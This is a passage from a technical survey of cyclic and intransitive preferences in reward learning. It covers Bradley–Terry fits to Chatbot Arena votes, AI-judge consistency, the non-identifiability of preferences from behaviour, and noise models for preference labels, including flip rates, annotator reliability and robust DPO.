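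This result would rule out Bradley–Terry, but establishing a majority cycle takes stronger evidence because all three majorities must be real. The evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for the weakest majority, which is C over A. If each vote between C and A were a fair coin toss, C would get at least six of ten votes 38% of the time, and at least 60 of a hundred about 3% of the time. So even with a hundred votes per pair, the case for a majority cycle would be much weaker than the case against Bradley–Terry.

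Testing each triad separately also becomes unreliable as the list of options grows. Thirty options contain 4,060 triads, so at the usual 5% level about 200 would look significant by chance. It is safer to test the cyclic component as a whole.

### One person's choices between gambles

The best-known evidence that individuals have circular preferences comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969) reported that some people's choices between gambles formed cycles.

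Someone can have cyclic preferences without making a mistake, by consistently following a simple rule. For example, a person choosing between two gambles might take the larger prize if the chances of winning differ by five percentage points or less, and the likelier prize otherwise. Given a 30% chance of $50, a 35% chance of $45 and a 40% chance of $40, this person prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

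Because people sometimes change their answers, Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which depends on how often a person chooses each option. But a person can fail this test without ever having a circular preference. Someone who switches between three consistent rankings from one occasion to the next can reproduce the votes in the three-answer example, just as the mixed group described earlier can.

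A stricter test asks whether any mixture of rankings could explain the choices. Every ranking of three options agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaging over any mixture of rankings therefore gives

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The vote shares in the three-answer example add up to 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.0, the highest sum that a mixture of consistent rankings can produce. If C had beaten A by 7–3 instead of 6–4, the sum would be 2.1, and no such mixture could match the vote shares exactly.

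Tversky's data satisfy this inequality. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered the data and argued that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals was still lacking. *Risky decision making* adds that later attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment did not find the pattern he reported, and that few participants behaved as rules like the one above predict. Singh and Davidov are less skeptical, citing several newer experiments and calling intransitivity "a recurring empirical phenomenon", though they acknowledge the debate over how common it is.

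The inequality can't settle the question, since a mixture that includes some circular preferences can also satisfy it. Still, the studies of gambles suggest that stable cycles are uncommon in individuals. They are weaker evidence about preferences between chatbot answers, which differ in many more ways than gambles that vary only in the size of the prize and the chance of winning it.

### Human votes on Chatbot Arena

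Much larger datasets come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators use Bradley–Terry to score the models and rank them on a public leaderboard.

Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. To find out how much of the cyclic component was due to chance, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and used them to simulate new votes 2,000 times, with the same number of votes on each pair. The real votes had a cyclic share of 4.2%, and the simulated votes averaged 2.5%. Only 0.8% of the simulations had a share as large as 4.2% (p = 0.008), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the real share.

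The misfit is small, though. The best Bradley–Terry scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the actual vote shares, while predicting a vote by coin toss has a loss of 1 bit. Part of the 0.0034 bits is sampling noise, and Xing estimates the real figure at roughly 0.0013 bits. In the three-answer example, the loss is about 0.082 bits, 24 times the raw Arena figure. No single loop stands out either. The most extreme triangle of models is about 3 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many triangles there are.

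The result also depends on how ties are counted. Users called a tie in 31% of the original votes. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, the evidence weakens to p = 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant if pairs with few decisive votes are added.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used a much larger Arena dataset, with 1.8 million votes on 129 models, and tested for a specific kind of misfit. Near-identical options differ in only a few details, so people who compare them may agree more about which is better than they would with very different options. To test this, the researchers multiplied the score gap between related models by a number k, which they estimated from the votes:

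log odds = k × (r(A) − r(B))

For unrelated models, k is fixed at 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With ties dropped, k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation (1.14 to 1.34), and 1.12 for other models from the same company (1.01 to 1.19). When k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%.

For example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The log odds around a loop from the larger model to the smaller one, then to a shared opponent and back, therefore sum to about 0.19 on average instead of zero.

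The estimates stay above 1 when ties are included, although some become much smaller:

| Relationship | Ties dropped | Ties as a separate outcome | Ties as half wins | Newer votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The last column comes from 135,634 votes on newer models. Together these three estimates differ significantly from ordinary Bradley–Terry (p = 0.004), but the individual estimates are imprecise. Xing's explanation, limited attention, would predict the opposite pattern, since people who overlook small differences should be less decisive about similar models.

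This misfit cannot create a majority cycle. Multiplying a score gap by a positive number changes the size of the majority but not which model wins, so the majorities still follow the order of the scores. Bakshi and colleagues found that their correction barely changed the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.9999 between the old and new scores.

They also tested a model that can represent cycles directly, along with other flexible alternatives to Bradley–Terry. On votes held out from training, these alternatives reduced the average loss by at most 0.2 millinats per vote, from about 1,050. (A millinat is a thousandth of a nat, the natural-log unit of loss, and 693 millinats make a bit.) They did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models that were not in the training data. The correction for related models, with only six extra parameters, reduced the loss on held-out votes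 by 0.96 millinats, but 0.91 of that came from predicting ties better. If Arena votes contain majority cycles, modeling them hardly improves predictions.

In both studies, though, the options are whole models, and the votes cover many prompts. If one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at advice, the votes could form a cycle between the models even if people never had circular preferences among three answers to one prompt. Conversely, cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts could cancel out. Bakshi and colleagues allowed each model's score to vary across 20 topics and still found the effect, but each topic contains many prompts. They also examined human judgments of summaries, where k was 1.17 for two summaries by the same model, but that effect did not appear in the training part of the dataset alone. A reward model scores individual answers to a particular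 prompt, and the Arena results do not show how often human judgments of such answers form cycles.

### AI judges

Developers can have an AI model compare every pair of answers to a prompt, which would be expensive with people. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for sets of four answers in *Voting with the Graph* and measured how often a judge's choices contained a cycle. The rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They also give a maximum of 6.7%, which is lower than the DeepSeek-V3.2 rate but matches the highest rate in their table of results for one judge, Qwen3-32B, under four different prompts.

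Random choices would produce far more cycles. Four answers form six pairs, so there are 64 possible outcomes without ties. Only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking, and the other 40, or 62.5%, contain a cycle. But random choice is a weak baseline, because each set in the test had one good answer and three worse ones. A judge that always recognized the good answer and guessed among the rest would produce a cycle only 25% of the time, which is still more often than the real judges did.

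Cycles are also rarer when the judge calls more ties, since a tie removes a link that could be part of a cycle. With a prompt that told Qwen3-32B to call a tie whenever it was in doubt, the cycle rate was 2.3% and accuracy was 76.8%. With the other three prompts, the cycle rate was 5.7–6.7% and accuracy was 82.0–85.7%. A judge can therefore have a low cycle rate because it calls many ties rather than because it is good at telling answers apart.

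Liu and colleagues assume that the cycles come mainly from random errors, and they propose a method for removing them. They acknowledge that some cycles may be genuine, for instance when one answer is more accurate and another more creative.

Pokharel and colleagues studied longer lists, of 325 to 698 people. They had three small language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, decide which of two people should get priority for housing or emergency care. The models compared about 40% of the pairs. The share of circular triads stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. The researchers contrast this with a Bradley–Terry simulation with evenly spaced scores, in which the share falls rapidly because most pairs in a long list have very different scores.

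This contrast is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry because the shorter lists were random samples from the full ones. A random triad from such a sample is also a random triad from the full list, so the expected share of cyclic triads is the same at every length, no matter how the judge chooses. But in the simulation, longer lists also cover a wider range of scores.

The study is more useful for comparing judges. Llama had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four datasets. Qwen had the lowest on three of them, yet its final rankings changed the least when the researchers repeated the process with a different sample of pairs. A judge can therefore produce relatively stable rankings even when its choices contain many cycles. A judge can also have no cycles and still choose poorly, as one that always picked the longer answer might.

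Scoring each answer separately rules out cycles, because numbers always have an order. It can also make an AI judge's preferences more stable. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answer that a judge had liked less to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Judges changed their preference about 35% of the time when they compared the answers directly, but only 9% when they scored them separately. However, separate scores are worse at distinguishing similar answers. In another test, where the answers were designed to be equally good, judges gave identical scores to 85–93% of the pairs but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons.

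## Why the labels alone do not reveal the cause of a contradiction

When annotators' votes form a cycle, either careless mistakes or lasting differences in taste could usually explain it, so a developer usually can't identify the cause from the votes alone. But the developer needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy. More careful voting should remove a cycle caused by mistakes, whereas "correcting" votes that reflect lasting differences in taste would override people who meant what they answered.

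### Two explanations of the same votes

Suppose first that all thirty annotators in the three-answer example share the ranking A, B, C. Then 12 of the 30 votes are mistakes: three for B over A, three for C over B and six for C over A.

Now suppose that nobody makes a mistake and the annotators come from the three groups described earlier: 40% rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. As before, 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

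Both explanations reproduce the votes exactly, but the chatbot should behave differently depending on which is true. If the first is true, it should give everyone answer A. If the second is true, always giving A will disappoint the 60% of users who prefer C, and the chatbot would do better to find out which group each user belongs to.

The first explanation is awkward because it requires annotators to get A against C wrong more than half the time. With ten votes, this could be bad luck. If annotators err 40% of the time on every pair, there is about a 17% chance that at least six out of ten will err on a given pair. If the 6–4 split persisted over thousands of votes, something would have to be biasing annotators toward C.

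Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, also consider annotators who have no preference but choose because the form requires it. A 7–3 vote for A over B could come from a population in which 40% prefer A and the other 60% pick at random. They prove that anonymous two-way votes reveal only the overall lean toward one option. When 70% choose A, anywhere from 0 to 60% of the answers could come from annotators with no preference. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help, because no test can do better than chance at distinguishing two explanations that predict identical votes.

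### Preferences and rationality come as a pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases and limitations. Even if we knew exactly how the person would act in every situation, any reward function would fit that behavior when paired with some planner. To prove this, they use a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behavior.

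Any ranking can therefore explain the three-answer votes if we assume that annotators made certain mistakes. Even the ranking C, B, A fits if they picked the worse answer in 18 of their 30 votes.

That explanation sounds absurd, and a preference for simple explanations normally gets rid of absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Take the shortest explanation that fits. Running its planner on its reward function gives the behavior, and a few more lines of code turn the behavior into any of these:

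- The person has no preferences and simply acts this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and is perfectly anti-rational.

Each of these is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart in which the reward function's sign is flipped and the planner flips it back. The counterpart is only two minus signs longer, so simplicity can't determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

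Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. This step is less secure, because if preferences and biases really do produce human behavior, the shortest program for that behavior may have to compute them. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, but equal length would still give no reason to choose it. In a note on an informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah adds that the proof is specific to program length and does not clearly extend to regularization, the complexity penalties used in practical machine learning.

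Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different one. Even someone who has read the agent's entire program can't tell whether the switch forced the agent away from what it wanted, freed it to do what it wanted, or changed what it wanted.

Economists face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the logarithm of each choice's probability is a reward function that always fits perfectly. In the three-answer example, this function gives A a reward of ln 0.7 when A appears with B and ln 0.4 when A appears with C. It reproduces the cycle because an answer's reward can depend on the other answer shown, but it only restates the vote shares and does not show which answer is best.

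### Are modest assumptions enough?

The usual reply is that people work out what others want all the time, so a few modest assumptions must suffice. Armstrong and Mindermann partly agree. They conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and hope that a minimal set of these would let a learner infer the rest. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* illustrates this with clickbait, roughly posts that people click on but don't really want to see. Programmers who label examples of clickbait must rely on their own ideas of what people really want. This works as long as users share those ideas.

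A commenter on that essay proposes two assumptions, that human values are simple and that people are fairly good at acting on them. Together they rule out the possibility that annotators usually pick the answer they like less. But they don't settle the three-answer example, because the first assumption favors a single shared ranking with 12 mistakes and the second favors three rankings with none.

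Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested assumptions like these on demonstrations in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid, and trained a neural network to learn how these people planned. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That assumption alone would still let the learner conclude that the person was trying to minimize their reward, so they also assumed either that the person was close to optimal or that the learner knew the reward in some tasks. Learning how the person planned could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them.

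When a learner has to assume a model of human behavior, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a huge error in the reward, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the dataset. More reassuringly, they also prove that under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. The condition roughly requires that once raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising the parameter further never makes that action more likely again.

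Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The learner estimated the pad's position more accurately as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play toward how they actually played. This is good evidence that better models of people help when there is a true answer to find. But the analysis assumes that a single reward best explains the behavior, and in the three-answer example we don't know whether one does.

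A known bias can even help a learner infer rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a rational person who moves away from a hole no matter which of two rewards is larger, so the learner can't infer anything about the rewards from the move. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but this helps the learner only if the person's optimism is known. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, treating people as less rational in comparisons where biases are likely to distort their judgment, but it still assumes that a reward function underlies the votes.

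Even an exact model of how people learn may not be enough to identify the cause of a contradiction. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail. An observer knows the user's decision rule but sees only the choices. However long the observer watches, a user who overlooks a quarter of all successes will act exactly like an attentive user whose options succeed three-quarters as often. Intervening can help with some biases. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will stop choosing it, while a user with strong confirmation bias will dismiss the failures and keep choosing it. This test won't expose the user who overlooks successes, because that user notices every failure.

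### Defaults, attention and reward

Xing's attention model applies this kind of ambiguity to comparisons. It splits the log odds for each pair into three parts:

log odds = default + attention × (reward difference)

The reward is the value that an annotator would give an answer after careful thought. The default is a pull toward one answer for other reasons, such as its position on the screen or its format. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that measures how strongly the reward difference affects the vote. Xing bases the formula on an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of finding out which option is better, so attention is low where checking takes a lot of effort. With no defaults and equal attention to every pair, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with rescaled rewards.

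The proof that votes can't separate the three parts is short. Choose any rewards and any levels of attention, and for each pair set

default = observed log odds − attention × (reward difference)

Substituting this into the model cancels the attention terms and leaves the observed log odds. The table shows this substitution for two opposite sets of rewards, with attention set to 1.

| Pair | Observed log odds | Default if A, B, C are worth 2, 1, 0 | Default if A, B, C are worth 0, 1, 2 |
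|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | −0.153 | 1.847 |
| B over C | 0.847 | −0.153 | 1.847 |
| C over A | 0.405 | 2.405 | −1.595 |

Both columns predict the same votes, so neither a larger network nor more votes could favor one over the other.

Without defaults, the model can't produce this cycle, because attention can shrink a majority but can't reverse it, and no rewards agree with all three majorities. If everyone shares the ranking A, B, C, a default must favor C when annotators compare it with A. Perhaps a brief, friendly question is easier to like at a glance than a recommendation that needs checking. Even without a default, the labels for a single pair don't determine both the reward difference and attention. The log odds of 0.847 for A over B could reflect a reward difference of 0.847 with attention of 1, or a difference of 8.47 with attention of 0.1.

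In the extreme case of an even split, if annotators have no default choice, either the answers are equally good or the annotators did not notice the difference. If a fluent answer contains a subtle but dangerous error, annotators may split 5–5, and Bradley–Terry training will then give the two answers equal scores. Xing therefore advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety questions.

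Low attention also makes each vote less informative. Suppose two answers have rewards that differ by 1, with no default and a known level of attention. By Xing's bound, identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error requires at least 4 votes when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1, and no number of votes is enough when it is 0.

### Measurements that separate the causes

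Asking the same annotators to compare A with B again shows whether they consistently disagree with each other or waver in their own answers. Ten annotators can be enough. If each picked A 70% of the time, the chance that all ten would repeat their first answers is only 0.4%. This assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so annotators who remember what they said will look more settled than they are.

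Asking annotators the same question again does not reveal whether some of them have no preference. In the population where 40% prefer A and 60% pick at random, people would change their answers 30% of the time, but people with different tastes who sometimes answer inconsistently could produce the same rate. Saravanan and colleagues prove that letting annotators decline to choose reveals how many have no preference. They also simulated comparisons dominated by noise, lasting disagreement or a lack of preference. Anonymous votes distinguished these cases little better than chance. Repeated questions identified lasting disagreement and the option to decline identified a lack of preference, but identifying all three reliably required both.

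Even lasting disagreement may not reflect a difference in values. Saravanan and colleagues note that annotators could instead be interpreting the task differently. An annotator who overlooks the same error every time will also appear to have a stable preference.

Recording who cast each vote also helps a learner estimate the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that when people's preferences differ, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal this average. For example, seven people may slightly prefer A while three strongly prefer B. If each vote carried a name or code and each person cast enough votes, a learner could estimate each person's rewards and then average them.

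Response times may help show how large a difference is. Xing analyzed an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference.

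That is far more information than the choice carried, but still very little, since identifying one of four equally common sizes takes 2 bits. Response times would be useful only if averaged over many votes. The task also tested perception rather than preference, and it did not include large differences that people overlook. An annotator who skims two long answers and misses a serious error may vote as quickly as one who finds the choice easy.

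The same data show why it matters which annotators judge which pairs. The effect of a given difference on the log odds was six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. Looking at one bar a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one full step in quality. This resembles a default, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning toward it.

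### Asking one person about all three pairs

The original thirty votes came from thirty people who each judged one pair. Ten people who each judged all three pairs would cast the same number of votes and reveal much more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when groups have systematically different preferences, two-way votes can mix those preferences in ways that no analysis can undo without further structure, so learners may need richer feedback, such as judgments on three options.

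If every vote were independent noise around the observed shares, a person would produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036. In total, 33% of people would cycle, whereas nobody would under the three-group explanation. With independent noise, the chance that none of ten people would cycle is 0.67¹⁰, or 1.8%.

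The rankings are an even better test. The three groups would produce only the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Under independent noise, each person has a 45% chance of giving one of these orders, so the chance that ten people all do is 0.03%.

Real annotators probably have stable tastes but sometimes make mistakes. If everyone has a consistent ranking but errs on each pair with probability e, the share of people who cycle is e(1 − e). With a 10% error rate, 9% of people would cycle, and a group of ten would produce no cycles 39% of the time. One cycle among ten people is therefore no reason to reject the three-group explanation. The test is also weaker if the 12 mistakes reflect a uniform 40% error rate, because then 24% of people would cycle and a group of ten would produce no cycles 6.4% of the time. With twenty people, that chance falls to 0.4%.

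Researchers should spread the three questions out among others, because someone who sees them in a row may adjust the last answer to fit the first two. Anyone whose answers form a cycle can then answer all three again. If independent noise caused the first cycle, the new answers would have only a 33% chance of forming a cycle, while someone who consistently judges one pair by brevity and another by thoroughness would produce the same cycle again.

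## Treating contradictions as noise

A noise model assumes that a reward function exists and that people's votes differ from it only because of mistakes. These mistakes account for any contradictions, so the learner looks for the rewards that make the actual votes most probable. Noise models make different assumptions about which votes are likely to be wrong, so what the learner needs to know besides the votes depends on the model.

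| Noise model | Where people err | What the learner must know or estimate, besides the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry or Boltzmann | Mostly on close calls | Nothing |
| Constant flip rate | Equally often on every pair | The flip rate |
| Annotator reliability | Some people more than others | Each person's error rates, from overlapping votes |
| Item-dependent flips | Some kinds of pair more than others | Features that predict errors |

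### Close calls

Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of a more general rule, Boltzmann choice. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this rule to treat comparisons, demonstrations and corrections alike, as choices from a set of options. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For two options this gives

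P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

When β is 0, people choose at random. As β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the better option approaches 1, and each comparison becomes a hard constraint on the rewards. With β at 1, people pick the worse option 48% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.1, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. The learner can set β to 1 because doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

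In the three-answer example, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all thirty votes. It is highest at the Bradley–Terry rewards given earlier, about 0.134 for A, 0 for B and −0.134 for C.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

At the maximum, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number: 11 for A, 10 for B and 9 for C. Those totals are almost equal, so the rewards are too. The model therefore predicts a nearly even split for each of the three pairs, even though a clear majority preferred one answer in each.

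However, a chatbot trained on these rewards may give some answers much more often than others. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behavior. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the best solution under this penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / penalty weight) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the three answers were equally likely at first and the penalty weight is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives answer A 75% of the time, B 20% and C 5%, even though most annotators who compared A with C preferred C.

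### What Bradley–Terry converges to

More votes in the same proportions would not change these rewards. Xing proves that when the log odds are small, Bradley–Terry training converges to approximately the rewards that minimize the sum, over all compared pairs, of

(share of comparisons spent on the pair) × (log odds − reward difference)²

This is a weighted least-squares projection, the same calculation that splits log odds into scores and a cyclic component. The rewards contain only the part that scores can explain. Xing also shows that the loss from discarding the cyclic component is roughly one-eighth of the weighted average of its square. For the three-answer example, that is 0.088 bits per comparison, close to the exact 0.082.

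The projection can also put the options in the wrong order, as it does in Xing's example of uneven attention, where the true order is A, B, C and every majority is right. The log odds are 1 unit for A over B, 1 unit for A over C and 5 units for B over C. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the scores work out as follows:

- A scores (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3.
- B scores (−1 + 5)/3 = 4/3.
- C scores (−1 − 5)/3 = −2.

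B now ranks above A, although A won their direct comparison.

| Pair | Observed log odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |

B ranks where it does because it beat C by a wide margin. Annotators easily notice the difference between B and C but overlook much of the larger difference between A and C. The fit, however, assumes that log odds measure all differences on the same scale.

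Exact maximum likelihood can also produce this result. If a unit is 0.4, A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model predicts that B beats A 53% of the time. With equal numbers of votes per pair, Bradley–Terry ranks options by Borda count, the average rate at which people prefer an option to the others, which is 60% for A and 64% for B. If a unit is larger than about 0.63, A ranks first again, because B already wins nearly all its comparisons with C and a larger unit can barely raise that rate.

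The order also depends on how often the developer asks about each pair. In the least-squares version, A moves back above B if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking without any annotator changing their mind.

### A constant rate of flipped labels

Bradley–Terry makes mistakes on easy pairs almost impossible, but an annotator can always click the wrong button. A simple remedy is to assume that some process reverses each label with the same probability ε, below one half:

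P(vote for A) = (1 − ε) × P(A over B) + ε × P(B over A)

This limits the influence of a stray vote. If someone votes for an answer whose reward is 10 lower, the Bradley–Terry loss is 10. With a flip rate of 5%, the loss is only 3.0.

Chowdhury and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it, times a constant. They compare two ways of adjusting the loss. The conservative loss counts each vote as 1 − ε of a vote for the winner and ε of a vote for the loser. Their own corrected loss subtracts the second part instead of adding it:

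corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss(winner over loser) − ε × loss(loser over winner)) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped labels, because the terms for the wrong order cancel.

With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the two losses pull the three-answer example in opposite directions:

| Loss | A over B treated as | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
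|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.134 | 0 | −0.134 |
| Conservative | 62% | 0.080 | 0 | −0.080 |
| Corrected | 83% | 0.225 | 0 | −0.225 |

Neither adjustment resolves the contradiction. Random flips pull every majority toward an even split, so undoing them makes the majorities larger and raises the sum of the log odds around the cycle from 2.10 to 3.91. A constant flip rate below one half can't turn a consistent set of majorities into a cycle, except by chance in a small sample, so this noise model can't explain a cycle that persists over thousands of votes.

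Chowdhury and colleagues assume the learner knows the flip rate, ε. In practice, they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data. Their bound on the error in the chatbot's parameters grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Keeping the same bound as with no flips therefore takes 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

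A weakness of the corrected loss is that it keeps pushing two answers' scores apart even when the gap is already large, whereas ordinary training stops. The push never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, this minimum is a third of the maximum push in ordinary training. If each pair has only one vote, a flexible network can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap forever, even when the vote was a mistake.

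### Annotators of different reliability

Some annotators make more mistakes than others. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two ways to model this. One multiplies the reward difference by a number between 0 and 1 for each annotator, where 0 means answering at random and 1 means following Bradley–Terry exactly. The other assumes an annotator is either fully attentive or guessing.

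Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a richer model in 1979. It gives each annotator a table of error rates, such as how often they call a tie when A is truly better. The likelihood of the votes on one pair is

P(votes) = sum over possible true answers t of P(t) × product over annotators of P(their vote if t is true)

Nobody knows the true answers or the error rates, so the method starts with a guess at the true answers, works out how often each annotator matches them, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. A few reliable annotators can then outweigh a less reliable majority. If the seven people who preferred A to B are each right 60% of the time, and the three who preferred B are each right 90% of the time, the probability that B is better is 98%.

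*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also allows for items that vary in difficulty. The probability that an annotator is right is 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease)), so even a skilled annotator does little better than chance on a hard item.

All these methods need several people to judge the same items and each person to judge many. The thirty annotators in the three-answer example cast one vote each, which reveals almost nothing about their individual reliability. Knowing their reliability might not help, because Dawid and Skene's model assigns a true answer to each pair separately and doesn't require those answers to be consistent with each other. If every annotator is right 70% of the time, the model returns the same cycle, with probabilities higher than the vote shares: 97% that A is better than B, 97% that B is better than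 C, and 84% that C is better than A.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested the approach on real disagreement, using the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They estimated a table for each annotator, with A, B and a tie as the possible answers. By this measure, MultiPref annotators were right 65% of the time on average, and most were right between 50% and 80% of the time. They dropped the pairs that the model classified as ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2. Under a simple majority vote, ties made up about 12% of each. They then gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. The table below shows how often the trained chatbots won on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

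| Chatbot and training data | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The gains are modest, and one of the four is negative. On the HelpSteer2 data, ordinary training made Llama slightly worse than no training, and the reliability model brought it roughly back to where it started. Some of the benefit probably comes from leaving out contested pairs. When Huang and colleagues only removed the pairs that MultiPref's annotators had reported being least confident about, Llama won 45.2%, compared with 45.4% when they used reliability estimates without the extra weighting. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators either, so the researchers used each vote's position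 in the list as a stand-in for a person. An AI judge decides the wins on Arena-Hard, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the new answers.

The method also assumes that disagreeing with others is a sign of unreliability. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the longer answer and 30% always prefer the shorter one. With two possible answers and no ties, the model fits best when it treats the majority as right 100% of the time and the minority as right 0% of the time. It then counts every minority vote as evidence for the longer answer. Huang and colleagues say that the "true" preference is a statistical summary and need not be objectively correct, but a chatbot trained on it would still ignore the minority. This is a serious risk in datasets where people disagree mostly about length and formatting.

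### Errors that depend on the item

Mistakes may also be more common on some pairs than on others, for instance when both answers are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary:

P(vote for A) = (1 − ε(pair)) × P(A over B) + ε(pair) × P(B over A)

A logistic regression estimates ε(pair), the pair's flip rate, from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the answers' rewards. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training favors the answer the annotator rejected.

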